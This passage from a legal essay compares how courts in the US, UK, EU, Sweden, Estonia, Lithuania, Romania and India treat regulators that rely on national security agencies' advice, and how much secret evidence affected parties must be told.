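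*Lavender* is hard to reconcile with the *Ealing* case, in which the Court of Appeal allowed the Audit Commission to cap a council's grade based on another inspectorate's rating. The best explanation is that the inspectorate had a statutory duty to judge what it rated, whereas the Agriculture Minister had no power over planning appeals. If so, an English regulator has a stronger legal position when a statute makes the security agency the judge of the security question than when the regulator just routinely agrees with the agency.

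### Pilots who lost their licences

*Jifry v. FAA* (2004) involved an extreme form of that arrangement. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, concluded from classified information that two Saudi pilots who held American certificates but lived abroad posed a security threat. It reported its finding to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots. Rules that the two agencies issued in January 2003 required the FAA to revoke a certificate after such a finding. The pilots denied that they were a threat and asked for the evidence, but they received only unclassified papers that did not contain the reasons for the finding.

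The D.C. Circuit upheld the revocations even though the FAA had not examined the finding at all, which looks like blind adoption under the *Tacoma* rule. Since the rules gave the security judgment to the TSA, the court reviewed the TSA's reasoning. The judges read the classified file without the pilots or their lawyers present and found substantial evidence for the conclusion, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. They also held that this procedure satisfied whatever constitutional protection foreign pilots living abroad might have.

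A licensing office that revokes licenses automatically will not discover when the TSA has identified the wrong person. The TSA let the pilots reply before it made its finding final, but they could do little more than deny it. The judges were therefore the only people outside the TSA who weighed the evidence, and they applied a lenient test without hearing an informed answer from the pilots.

### Chinese carriers in the United States

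In April 2020 a group of government departments led by the Department of Justice recommended on security grounds that the FCC revoke the operating authority of China Telecom (Americas), the American subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned carrier. The FCC ordered the company to show why it should keep the authority, took several rounds of written argument, and revoked it in 2021.

The FCC adopted much of the departments' reasoning but also made its own findings. It found that China's government could use its ownership and control of the company to access or disrupt American communications. It also found that the company's dealings with the departments showed that they could not trust it to keep security promises, which ruled out a milder remedy such as a stricter agreement. The departments had also submitted classified evidence, but the FCC stated that the unclassified evidence was enough by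 itself.

In *China Telecom (Americas) v. FCC* (2022), the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation as reasoned and supported by substantial evidence. It rejected the company's claim to a live hearing before a judge because the written exchange had given the company a fair chance to respond. *Pacific Networks v. FCC* (2023) reached the same result for two carriers that belonged to another Chinese state-owned group. The court again accepted a combination of state ownership and untrustworthy conduct as grounds for revocation and found written submissions sufficient.

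Neither ruling required proof that a carrier had spied on anyone. The FCC inferred a risk from the companies' ownership, Chinese law and their record with American officials, and the court let it act before harm occurred. The finding about each company's own conduct is the best answer to a complaint of guilt by nationality, because each had an opportunity to contest it. An order based on ownership alone would have been easier to challenge.

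### Huawei's challenge in Sweden

Sweden's telecoms regulator, the Post and Telecom Authority (PTS), relied more heavily on its advisers. The conditions it set in October 2020 for an auction of 5G frequencies barred the winners from using equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE in central functions of the new networks. Operators also had to remove existing equipment from the two companies by January 2025. Swedish law required the PTS to consult the Security Service and the Armed Forces, and both judged that Chinese suppliers posed a risk because China's government could pressure them.

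Huawei argued that nobody had produced evidence of wrongdoing and that the ban was disproportionate. The Stockholm administrative court ruled against it in 2021, as did the appeal court in 2022. The courts gave great weight to the two agencies' advice because they considered the agencies best placed to see the whole threat to Sweden. They found it sufficient that the PTS had consulted the right specialists and adopted a measure that matched their advice.

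Deferring to the security agencies is reasonable for a judgment about Chinese state power, on which a telecoms regulator has no special knowledge. It works less well for the rest of the decision. Whether a given function in a 5G network is sensitive, and whether an operator could contain the risk by cheaper means, are engineering questions on which the PTS is the expert. If courts defer to the agencies on the whole decision, the regulator's own knowledge may never be used.

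### Elisa and the Estonian permits

An Estonian dispute has put that question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Elisa Eesti runs one of Estonia's three nationwide mobile networks. Its core network, which manages traffic, uses equipment from Ericsson and Nokia, but its radio network, the base stations that phones connect to, used Huawei's. In 2022 the company applied to the Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority (TTJA) for the permission that Estonian law requires. According to Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*, the TTJA consulted the Cybersecurity Council of the government's Security Committee, as the law required, and then granted only temporary permits, which ran until the end of 2025 for 5G equipment and the end of 2029 for older networks.

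The main reason was the manufacturer, not the technical features of any component. Estonian law lists 12 criteria for deciding whether a supplier is high-risk. Some concern the supplier's home country, such as whether it respects democratic principles, has carried out cyberattacks on EU states, or subjects companies to state authority without independent judicial control. Elisa complained to the Tallinn Administrative Court on 1 December 2022, according to the law firm COBALT. Elisa argued that the authorities had not shown that a risk existed, how likely it was to materialize, or what damage it could do. The Tallinn court referred six questions to the Court of Justice.

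On 19 March 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta proposed that member states may in principle exclude equipment because its manufacturer poses a security risk, according to the CJEU press release *Advocate General Ćapeta* (2026). In her view, they may not do so on "a general suspicion". They must specifically assess how the operator will use the equipment and the risks of that use, and a court must be able to review the decision, including its proportionality. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges deliberate, and the Court often follows the proposal but does not have to.

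The Advocate General's test, quoted in Covington's *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026), has three parts. The authority should consider the intended use of the equipment, whether risks associated with the manufacturer's home state carry over to the manufacturer, and whether the manufacturer's risks carry over to the particular hardware and software. Geopolitical concerns alone do not justify a restriction, which is lawful only if the risk is "genuine, present and sufficiently serious in the particular case", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Huawei ban faces EU law test as adviser weighs telecom security clash*.

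Evidence about China's government can only help show whether the home state's risks carry over to Huawei. How Elisa uses the equipment and how risky that particular hardware is are technical questions about networks. Only the radio network is in dispute, and a fault or hidden function in one base station may do less harm than one in the core, which carries all the network's traffic. A security agency may be the best judge of whether Beijing can compel Huawei to cooperate, but the TTJA should be better at judging what Huawei could then do with a base station in Tartu.

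It is uncertain how strict the test will be in practice. Courthouse News reported the opinion as requiring real proof of a threat, and Elisa called it "positive". But Covington notes that Ćapeta left the matter to the Estonian court while broadly approving the level of detail that the Estonian system requires in a risk assessment. MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* also leaves the authorities some discretion, because it describes the equipment, the manufacturer and the home state as examples of what an assessment may cover. An authority could probably satisfy the test with a short, reasoned finding for each type of equipment, but probably not by citing a list of banned companies.

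Ćapeta accepted that EU courts cannot make the risk assessment themselves, because it requires deep technical, political and security knowledge. The authorities must still give reasonable explanations for finding a genuine risk, and national courts may use special techniques to examine sensitive information. She also allowed the authorities to draw on assessments by EU institutions and other national bodies. Estonia had cited several, including the "5G Toolbox", a set of non-binding measures agreed by the member states. Relying on such assessments is easier to defend than relying on an unseen opinion, because much of the material is public and Elisa could dispute it. But these documents assess types of supplier for the whole Union, so they cannot show how Elisa used its equipment.

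Judging whether a restriction is proportionate requires facts that intelligence services are unlikely to collect. The Estonian court has to consider how long Elisa had to adapt after the new law was first proposed, and which risks a prudent operator should have foreseen. If the burden is disproportionately heavy, the state may owe compensation even though the restriction is justified. Scott Marcus, a telecoms economist quoted by Courthouse News, warned that replacing equipment could cost operators far more than most experts had assumed. Someone has to estimate those costs before the decision is made, and the security agency has no reason to do so.

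By September 2026 the Court of Justice had not given judgment, according to Mondaq's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions*. Elisa's 5G permit had expired before Ćapeta gave her opinion, and by then the company had replaced most of its network equipment with Nokia's. A ruling in Elisa's favour may lead to compensation but is unlikely to restore the old network.

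### Opinions that bind the regulator

The TTJA had to consult the Cybersecurity Council before deciding. In Lithuania the security body's opinion can decide the outcome, and the Court of Justice has two joined cases on whether that is lawful. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Lithuania allowed public buyers to exclude companies from contracts on national security grounds. Autovici lost the chance to sell and hire out cars because the competent authority told the buyer that the company had connections with foreign actors regarded as a threat. Skinest Baltija lost a contract for railway equipment because of similar information and two 2018 government decrees that had barred it from earlier contracts.

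In his opinion of 8 September 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi would let a state choose the body that assesses national security and make that body's opinions binding on other authorities (CJEU, *Advocate General Biondi*, 2026). The security body would itself have to assess all the circumstances of the individual case, respect proportionality and fundamental rights, give reasons, and be open to challenge in court. The company would have to learn at least the substance of the decision, and the court would have to see everything, including the confidential material. The opinion extends to companies the approach that the Court took to residence permits in *NW and PQ*.

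Biondi also said the evidence must be relevant to the contract in question and recent enough to show a current threat, which makes a decision based on 2018 decrees somewhat hard to defend. But he left it to the security body to judge relevance and to decide how long the exclusion lasts. According to Mondaq's summary, excluded companies would not have the protections that EU procurement law gives to firms barred for misconduct, namely a maximum period of exclusion and "self-cleaning", the chance to be readmitted by proving they have reformed. The security body would therefore have a great deal of power, and the only outside check on it would be a court that reads the whole file and is willing to disagree.

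A 2021 Romanian law allows telecoms operators to use 5G equipment only from manufacturers that the government has authorized on the basis of a binding opinion from the Supreme Council of National Defence. Moise (2026) reports in *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat* that the council rejected Huawei's application on 21 February 2024 and that the prime minister signed the formal refusal eight days later. Huawei sued, arguing that the refusal rested on no objective assessment and no concrete findings about its activities. The authorities replied that the institutions responsible for national security had analysed the risks. On 1 July 2026 the Bucharest Court of Appeal suspended the case until the Court of Justice rules in *Elisa Eesti*.

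If the Court of Justice adopts Biondi's approach, the prime minister's quick signature would matter little, and the Romanian judges would have to determine whether the council had assessed Huawei individually and given reasons. A pending revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act could move the assessment further from national regulators by empowering the European Commission to designate high-risk suppliers for the whole Union. Regulators would then be acting on the Commission's judgment, and Ćapeta's demand for a specific assessment of each use would be harder to meet.

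### Two Indian rulings

India's courts have read secret files in two similar disputes and reached opposite results. In *Madhyamam Broadcasting v. Union of India* (2023), the information ministry had refused to renew the broadcasting permission of MediaOne, a Malayalam-language news channel, because the home ministry had denied it security clearance. The channel did not learn why clearance was denied. The Kerala High Court read a file the government had submitted in a sealed envelope, and upheld the refusal.

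The Supreme Court read the file too, and quashed the refusal. The home ministry had relied on the channel's critical reporting about the government and its alleged links with Jamaat-e-Islami Hind, an Islamic organisation that was not banned. The judges held that critical reporting was no ground for refusing a licence and that the material did not support the alleged links. They accepted that the executive is better placed than a court to judge national security, but held that merely invoking it does not end the court's review. The state must still show material from which a reasonable person could draw the same conclusion. The Court also objected to the use of a sealed envelope as unfair to the channel.

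Two years later, on 15 May 2025, the Bureau of Civil Aviation Security, which regulates security at Indian airports, revoked the clearance of Çelebi, a Turkish-owned company that handled baggage and cargo. India and Pakistan had been fighting days earlier, and Turkey had sided with Pakistan. The bureau cited national security without giving details, and it did not give the company a hearing beforehand, although the aviation security rules provide for one. A single judge of the Delhi High Court dismissed Çelebi's challenge in July 2025. After reading the intelligence in a sealed envelope, he found compelling security reasons for the revocation, including a risk of espionage, and found that a prior hearing could have defeated its purpose.

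The facts explain part of the difference. Ground handlers work beside aircraft and cargo, and an armed conflict had just paused, so the regulator had an argument for acting first and explaining later. MediaOne's renewal was not an emergency, and the refusal restricted the press. But urgency justifies a temporary suspension more easily than a permanent revocation, and it cannot justify denying the company a hearing afterwards. The Delhi ruling also carries less authority than the Supreme Court's, because it came from a single judge and could be appealed to a larger bench of the same court.

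### What separated permitted from unlawful reliance

Courts looked first for the body legally responsible for the judgment, and secrecy alone did not decide any of these cases. FERC and the EPA had to decide for themselves, so they were responsible for mistakes in the advice they adopted. The Housing Minister in *Lavender* gave away a decision that Parliament had assigned to him. The FAA had no such decision to make, so the D.C. Circuit examined the TSA's judgment instead. The arrangement in *GM* fails whether responsibility lies with the regulator or the security agency, because the regulator could not examine the opinion and the agency had not made the reasoned, individual assessment that the law required.

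The FCC's orders were the easiest to defend because the commission treated the departments' advice as the start of its own proceeding and based its findings on evidence the carriers could answer. A regulator that can build its case from open material makes its decision much easier to defend by doing so, even if the secret material is stronger. When the reasons stay secret, as they did for the Saudi pilots, MediaOne and Çelebi, the outcome depends on what the judges require the file to show. Two Indian courts read the government's evidence against MediaOne, and only the second found that it did not support the allegations.

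The American rulings against reliance in this group concern rivers, fuel and radiation. The government won all three American cases that turned on security advice. Those cases had stronger records than *Ergon*, so they do not prove that American judges excuse weak security advice. They also give little indication of how a court would treat a security agency's recommendation as poor as the Energy Department's in *Ergon*. European law is moving towards an explicit answer in *Elisa Eesti* and *Autovici*, where both Advocates General would require an assessment of the particular company and the particular use, regardless of who makes it.

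## What the affected party must be told

The Chinese carriers could contest the case against them because the FCC had built it from open evidence. When a regulator relies on secret evidence, the affected party can answer only the part that is disclosed. Courts in Strasbourg, Luxembourg, London and Washington have each set a minimum for disclosure, but they disagree about how much it includes and whether a state may ever disclose less.

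### A conclusion, a gist and the evidence

Suppose a regulator, on the advice of a security service, withdraws the licence of a firm that maintains software for telephone networks, and the firm asks why. How well the firm can respond to the security concerns depends on what it is told.

| What the firm receives | Content | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare conclusion | The firm is a risk to national security | Deny it |
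| Gist | In spring 2025 one of its senior engineers gave a foreign military institute the network plans of two customers | Check its access logs, question its engineers, show that the plans were already public |
| Full evidence | An informant's report that names the engineer, with copies of his messages | Also dispute the informant's honesty, the translation and the authenticity of the messages |

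A gist helps only if it is specific enough for an innocent firm to disprove. "The firm has links with a foreign military" is hardly better than the bare conclusion, because the firm must guess which customer, employee or investor the intelligence service has in mind. Even a specific gist leaves the firm at a disadvantage, because the firm cannot find out, for example, that the informant is a former employee it dismissed for theft.

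### How the Strasbourg court weighs secrecy against safeguards

The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from EU law, set a high standard for disclosure in a detention case, *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009). After the September 2001 attacks, Britain held without trial foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport. A tribunal reviewed each detention, partly on closed evidence that only special advocates could see on the detainees' behalf. Special advocates are security-cleared lawyers who represent an excluded person in a closed hearing but may not freely communicate with that person afterwards.

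The Court held that a special advocate can do little for detainees who do not know enough to give useful instructions. It said that someone accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, for example, could offer an alibi without seeing the evidence. But a hearing was unfair if the open material contained only general assertions and the closed material was decisive. Four of the detainees won on this point, including two who knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorism, but not what connected the money to terrorism.

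In *Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights accepted much less disclosure when a man's career was at stake. In September 2006 the Czech National Security Authority revoked the clearance that Regner needed as deputy to a vice-minister of defence. It called him a risk to national security but did not identify the confidential information it relied on. According to Preziosi (2017), a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, the intelligence service's information suggested that he could no longer keep secrets. The Czech courts read the file and upheld the decision without telling him the gist of it.

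Human Rights Law Centre's *Employee denied access to reasons for security clearance revocation* (2018) records that a majority of the judges found no breach of Regner's right to a fair trial. They relied mainly on the powers of the Czech courts, which were independent, could read every classified document and could order disclosure if they found the secrecy unjustified. The majority thought at least a brief explanation to Regner would have been desirable, but did not require one. Preziosi called the judgment controversial. Its weakness is that a judge who reads the file without the affected party's input can tell whether it supports the agency's conclusion, but is less able to tell whether its contents are true.

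The state still has to provide real safeguards. In *Aydoğan and Dara Radyo Televizyon Yayıncılık Anonim Şirketi v. Turkey*, the European Court of Human Rights applied the same test to a broadcasting company. It criticised a Turkish court for not assessing the merits itself and for relying on documents that the company had not received even in summary.

*Muhammad and Muhammad v Romania* (2020) turned this approach into a method. The applicants were two Pakistani men, living in Romania on student visas, whom Romania expelled in 2012 on the strength of classified intelligence. Article 6 of the Convention, which guarantees a fair trial, does not cover immigration proceedings, as the immigration law site EIN notes. The Court therefore applied a separate guarantee, in Protocol No 7 to the Convention, that lets lawfully resident foreigners argue against their expulsion. Its test proceeds as follows:

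1. The Court asks whether the state limited the person's right to know the factual reasons for the expulsion or to see the documents in the file.
2. It asks whether an independent authority, such as a court, checked that national security required those limits in the particular case. A missing or superficial check does not by itself breach the Convention, but the Court then examines the safeguards more strictly.
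3. It asks whether safeguards made up for the limits. It considers how much relevant factual information the person received, whether the person knew how the procedure worked, whether a lawyer who could see the file represented them, and whether an independent body could verify the evidence.
4. It weighs the limits and safeguards together. The less a person learned, and the more serious the consequences, the stronger the safeguards must be. The state may never destroy the essence of the right.

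Romania failed this test. Its judges had not examined whether the secrecy was necessary, and the two men had learned little beyond the numbers of the legal provisions. Their lawyers had no security clearance, and the court had not told the men they could hire lawyers who did. The day after the first ruling, the intelligence service issued a press release that described the allegations in more detail than the court had given the men. That release makes it difficult to argue that security prevented the court from giving them a gist.

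Judges Yudkivska, Motoc and Paczolay (2020), dissenting in *Muhammad and Muhammad v. Romania*, objected that the majority had departed substantially from *Regner*. The objection has some force, since Regner had also received no facts and had lost. The best distinction is that the Czech courts had considered whether the secrecy was justified and the Romanian courts had not. But this means that the Convention does not always guarantee a gist, and that a regulator cannot know in advance how much it must disclose. A cautious regulator would provide a gist anyway, so that it depends less on a judge's later view of the other safeguards.

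### The fixed minimum in European Union law

In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, removed much of that uncertainty for cases under EU law. The case concerned a man with French and Algerian nationality who had lived lawfully in Britain from 1990 to 2005 and had eight children with his British wife. Britain refused him entry in September 2006 on public security grounds. He appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a tribunal that can hear closed evidence, which found that he had been involved in terrorism in 1995 and 1996. SIAC admitted in its open judgment that "little of the case against" him had been disclosed to him, and none of it on "the critical issues".

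The English Court of Appeal considered SIAC's reasons sufficient when the open and closed judgments were read together. It asked the Court of Justice whether EU law entitled ZZ to know the essence of the grounds for the decision even if a court had found that disclosing it would harm state security. The Court of Justice answered that he must learn the essence "in any event". Protecting state security could not justify denying him the right to be heard, because that would make his right to challenge the decision ineffective.

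The Court treated the evidence behind the grounds differently. A state may withhold it when strictly necessary, because disclosure can endanger someone's life or reveal how an agency investigates. The state must prove that disclosure would do harm, and the national court may not presume it. If evidence is withheld, the court must consider whether the secrecy makes it less convincing. In the invented example, the telecoms firm would be entitled to the gist of the grounds, while the informant's report could stay secret.

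The legal organisation Justice Initiative's *Case Watch* noted that the Court had rejected its Advocate General's proposal to treat deportation differently from detention or the freezing of property. This is the main difference from Strasbourg, where a person with less at stake may be told less. WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014) reports that when the case returned to England, the Court of Appeal accepted that confidentiality could affect how the state informed ZZ of the essence of the grounds against him, but could not excuse a failure to inform him.

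The same minimum applied in *GM*, where Hungary had to tell a refugee the substance of the grounds against him in a form he could use in his defence.

Companies have this right too. In *protectus* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a Slovak firm that held a national security clearance and a certificate for handling classified EU documents. The National Security Authority learned, among other things, that the firm or its directors were under criminal investigation and that the firm had paid "unusual sums" to other companies under investigation. The authority let the firm comment on this unclassified information but did not disclose the classified documents it also held. In August 2020 it revoked the clearance and, as a consequence, the certificate.

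The Court held that the Charter covered the EU certificate but not the Slovak national clearance, because EU law does not regulate access to a state's own secrets. But the firm had lost the certificate only because it had lost the clearance, so it could not challenge the loss of the certificate without knowing why it had lost the clearance. It was therefore entitled to the grounds for both. A firm that held only the national clearance would have had no such right under EU law.

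The judgment also explains what a national court should do when an authority withholds information. The court must read all the material and decide for itself whether secrecy is justified. If it is not, the authority may disclose the missing grounds and evidence. If it still refuses, the court judges the decision only on what the firm has seen. If secrecy is justified, the court may consider a summary of the information or evidence, but the firm must still learn the essence of the grounds. The authority may instead drop some grounds and disclose the essence of those it keeps, but it must then justify its decision on those alone. This procedure adapts an earlier sanctions ruling, *Kadi II*, to companies.

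Under this procedure the court does not have to disclose secrets itself, so the state keeps control of them but may lose the case. Slovakia's existing arrangement, as the Slovak court described it, did not expose the state to that risk. A lawyer could see the classified papers only if the authorities agreed, no court could review a refusal, and the lawyer could not tell the client what the papers contained. The Court of Justice found such access insufficient if the national court could not hold an unjustified refusal against the authority.

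The Lithuanian procurement cases *Autovici* (C-271/25) and *Skinest Baltija* (C-334/25) are a further test of the minimum, on which the CJEU had not ruled when it published Advocate General Biondi's opinion. According to the CJEU, he proposed that an excluded bidder should have the right to learn the substance of the decision, to comment and to see the file, though the state could still withhold classified information if disclosing it would endanger security. He did not think that tender documents had to mention possible exclusion on security grounds, since a careful bidder should know the general law. A firm might therefore first hear of the problem when it is excluded.

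Biondi's model raises the question of who must answer the firm. Maculevičienė, in *The Balance Between National Security and EU Public Procurement Law*, warns of an "accountability gap" if the security body assesses the threat, another authority runs the tender and neither responds to the firm's objections. She considers the arrangement compatible with EU law only if there is effective independent oversight throughout. In Slovak immigration cases, the authority that had to explain the decision could not obtain a summary from the intelligence service. The body that holds the facts should therefore be required to write the gist, and the regulator should make sure the affected party receives it in time to reply.

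### Liberty and lesser interests in British law

British judges adopted the strict standard of *A and Others* for control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects without a trial. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), as EIN summarises the ruling, the House of Lords held that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations to instruct a special advocate effectively, however strong the closed evidence may be. Lord Hoffmann agreed only because he felt bound by the Strasbourg court's decision, which he considered wrong. He thought that a hearing could be fair without this disclosure and that the new rule might destroy the control order system.

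The phrase "however strong" is important because it prevents a judge from relying on the strength of a closed file to conclude that no answer could make a difference. The file is persuasive partly because nobody has answered it, and a suspect with an innocent explanation would seem just as guilty on paper.

*Home Office v Tariq* (2011) created an exception. Tariq, an immigration officer, lost his security clearance after police arrested his brother and a cousin in an investigation into a suspected plot against airliners. The government did not claim that he was involved. He sued for race and religious discrimination, and the employment tribunal planned to hear some of the Home Office's evidence in closed session. The Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to a gist of that evidence because his liberty was not at stake, he was seeking damages, and the tribunal could fairly decide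 the claim with the help of a special advocate. Lord Kerr dissented, arguing that a party's right to know the opposing case should not depend on the type of claim.

The majority worried that if the Home Office had to choose between revealing its vetting information and losing the case, anyone refused a clearance could sue and get either the information or a payment. Tariq also faced a real difficulty, because to prove discrimination he needed to show that the official reason was not the true one, which is hard to do without knowing the official reason in any detail.

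*AF* and *Tariq* both concerned individuals, and a company that loses a licence falls somewhere between the two cases. Like AF, the company is defending itself against a restriction imposed by the state, though it is not under curfew. The bigger the effect on its business, the stronger its argument for the *AF* standard. EU law gave ZZ a firmer guarantee than *Tariq* would have, but few people arriving in Britain can rely on it since Brexit.

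### The American right to the unclassified record

Before the government takes away a protected interest, American courts generally require it to disclose the unclassified material it intends to use, but they let it withhold classified material. The rule comes from *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), which concerned two organisations that the Secretary of State had designated together as a foreign terrorist organisation. The D.C. Circuit held that the Secretary, after reaching a tentative decision, had to notify them, disclose the unclassified basis for it and let them respond at least in writing. She could postpone these steps until after the designation only if she showed a specific need.

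The court extended this protection to a company in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). The President had prohibited Ralls, which was Chinese-owned, from completing or keeping its purchase of four American wind farm companies on security grounds. The court held that Ralls should have had access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. But the unclassified papers may contain none of the reasons, as happened to the pilots in *Jifry*.

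The D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) applied the rule to a Pentagon list. Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Hesai makes lidar sensors, which use light to measure distances and help cars drive themselves. The Secretary listed Hesai in January 2024, and it sued in May. In October he withdrew the listing and immediately relisted the company, with additional reasons and evidence. Hesai had received neither the unclassified material nor a chance to reply before that second decision.

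The government could owe Hesai a hearing only if the listing affected an interest that the Constitution protects. Under the "stigma-plus" test, a company must show not only damage to its reputation but also the loss of a legal right or broad exclusion from its trade. Hesai relied on the loss of a right. The Defense Department may not buy from listed companies, and the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy may not give them certain contracts, grants or loans. The government objected that Hesai had not named any contract it wanted, but the court said it was enough that Hesai had lost its right to compete for government contracts on the same terms as others. The drone maker DJI, whose case the court had decided four days earlier, had argued only that being listed shut it out of its trade.

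The government then argued that companies warned in advance could hide their ownership or move assets into new entities. The court accepts that officials may act first when notice would defeat the purpose, as when they seize a yacht that its owner could sail away. But the Secretary had not explained how notice would lead a publicly traded company already on the list to do either. The ruling requires regulators to support claims of evasion with facts about the particular company.

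The trial court had held that any procedural error was harmless because Hesai had not shown what it would have submitted. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because Hesai had lost the opportunity to respond to specific evidence before the decision was final, and the court could not presume that Hesai's response would have changed nothing. This reasoning also suggests that a strong file does not make disclosure unnecessary, as the House of Lords had recognised in *AF*.

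In August 2026 the court sent the matter back so that the Secretary could give Hesai the process it was due, but left the 2024 listing in place. The Secretary had listed Hesai again in June 2026, this time with published reasons, because Congress had amended the law to require them. Publishing reasons with a decision does not give a company a chance to respond before it is made, and the judges remarked that the Secretary might already have repeated the failure. Hesai may therefore win on procedure and remain on the list.

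American law requires disclosure before the decision unless the government shows a specific reason to wait. But the amount disclosed depends on how officials have marked the documents, and the unclassified papers may leave out the fact that decided the case. If the hypothetical telecoms firm were American and the engineer appeared only in a classified report, the firm could receive press cuttings and never learn about him. In the EU, the firm would still have to be told the essence of the allegation.

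### When even a gist could reveal a source

Governments object that a gist can identify a source as surely as a document can, for example by describing a meeting that only three people attended. The Court of Justice separated the grounds from the evidence partly to avoid this problem, but this does not help when so few people know a fact that stating it identifies the informant. Gists may also be dangerous in combination, because a hostile intelligence service that collects them from many cases may work out what an agency is able to learn.

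This objection is strong in individual cases but weaker as a basis for general policy. In *protectus*, the security authority first refused to show the firm's lawyer any classified document. After the court asked it to reconsider, it released two and withheld the rest to protect its sources, so the initial refusal had covered documents the lawyer could safely see. The Romanian press release is similar evidence that an agency may withhold facts it is prepared to publish. Neither case shows how often a gist would expose someone, and outsiders cannot count such cases because they cannot see the files. But Dutch authorities routinely tell applicants the substance of the reasons in immigration cases, so a duty to do so is at least workable.

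The case for giving people a gist rests on what happens when they receive one. In ZZ's open hearing, for example, the Home Secretary made several specific allegations, about stays in Italy and Belgium, contact with certain people and possession of large sums of money. SIAC found ZZ's account and evidence on these points credible and relevant to some extent. It still rejected his denial of involvement in the terrorist network, for reasons it gave only in the closed judgment, and he could not answer points he had not been told about. This does not prove that the closed case was wrong, but SIAC would not have heard his explanations of the open allegations if he had not been told what they were.

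Officials can often reduce the risk by omitting details from a gist or making them less specific. The telecoms firm needs to know which plans were allegedly shared and roughly when, so that it can check its logs, but it may not need to know which institute received them. If the date would identify the informant, the service could give a longer period, although the firm would then have more logs to search and a less certain answer. Eventually the gist becomes as vague as "links with a foreign military" again. The affected party cannot judge whether that vagueness was necessary, so a court that has read the file must decide.

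In some cases, no wording can both protect the source and give the party something to answer. EU law then requires the state either to disclose the essence of a ground or to stop relying on it. A prosecutor faces a similar choice when a conviction depends on an informant who cannot safely testify. If the state drops the ground, it may have to leave a licence with a dangerous company. *Tariq* avoids this by letting some cases proceed without a gist, but the affected party then bears the risk that a mistake goes uncorrected.

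The EU solution is easier to defend when the state takes away something the party already has, because the state can choose when to act, may have other grounds and can sometimes use a milder measure. For example, the regulator could keep the telecoms firm away from sensitive customers because its logs are poorly secured, which an ordinary inspection can prove. The *Tariq* solution is easier to defend when a person asks for access to secrets, since the state has few alternatives and a wrong refusal leaves the person free to work elsewhere. Regner's case is harder to place, because he already held his clearance and lost his post with it.

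A gist that is dangerous to disclose one year may be harmless two years later, for example because the source has moved abroad or the operation has ended. Mondaq notes that Biondi would require periodic review of procurement exclusions, which would give the authority a regular opportunity to disclose more. Officials could make this easier by drafting the gist with the original assessment, while the analyst who knows which details would expose the source is still working on the case.

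## How courts check evidence that stays secret

The hypothetical telecoms firm can answer a gist, but it cannot question the informant behind it. Someone independent, usually a judge, has to examine the informant's report instead. This protects the firm only if the judge sees the underlying evidence and is willing to disagree with the agency.

### The minimum for an effective remedy

In August 1990 Britain detained Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist whom it wanted to deport to India as a threat to national security. It was still holding him when the European Court of Human Rights ruled on his case, *Chahal v United Kingdom*, in November 1996. The English courts could not judge whether the detention was justified, because the government had not shown them all the material. An advisory panel that included a Court of Appeal judge could review everything, but Chahal had no right to a lawyer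 before it and received only an outline of the grounds. The panel could not bind the Home Secretary, and its advice stayed secret.

The Court held that the panel was not a court, so Britain had breached Chahal's right to have a court review his detention. It accepted that secret evidence might be unavoidable, but said the authorities could not be "free from effective control by the domestic courts" whenever they invoked national security. Because experienced judges on the panel had been able to review all the evidence, the Court was still satisfied that the Home Secretary had at least some basis for the detention. Review by advisers who have read the file may prevent baseless decisions, but the affected party also needs a reviewer with the power to overturn a decision.

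Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a remedy before a national body, not necessarily a court, that can examine the substance of a complaint and grant relief. In earlier cases about secret surveillance and job vetting, the European Court of Human Rights had required only a remedy "as effective as can be". Britain relied on that standard in Chahal v. United Kingdom, but the Court refused to apply it to Chahal's complaint that he would face ill-treatment in India, because how dangerous he was had no bearing on that risk.

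The European Court of Human Rights' *Al-Nashif v. Bulgaria* (2002) concerned whether courts could review the security claim itself. Al-Nashif, a stateless man who taught religion, had lived lawfully in Bulgaria since 1992 with his wife and two children. In 1999, the head of the Interior Ministry's passport department ordered his deportation without giving reasons to him, his lawyer or any independent body. The government later argued that it had to protect an unsettled Muslim community from fundamentalism. Bulgarian law required courts to reject appeals against such orders without asking whether the security concern was genuine.

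The Court accepted that the executive's view of a threat carries significant weight. But an independent body must be able to intervene if the claim "has no reasonable basis in the facts", or if officials interpret "national security" in a way that is unlawful or contrary to common sense. For expulsions, Article 13 requires at least that this body knows the reasons, even if the public does not, and can reject a security claim it finds arbitrary or unreasonable. It must also hear both sides in some form, if necessary through a security-cleared representative, and weigh the effect on the person's family.

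A reviewing body could meet this minimum and still uphold a decision that it would not have made itself. Article 47 of the EU Charter is stricter about who does the reviewing. The European Database of Asylum Law's *Al-Nashif v Bulgaria* notes that it guarantees a remedy before a court, whereas Article 13 requires only a "national authority".

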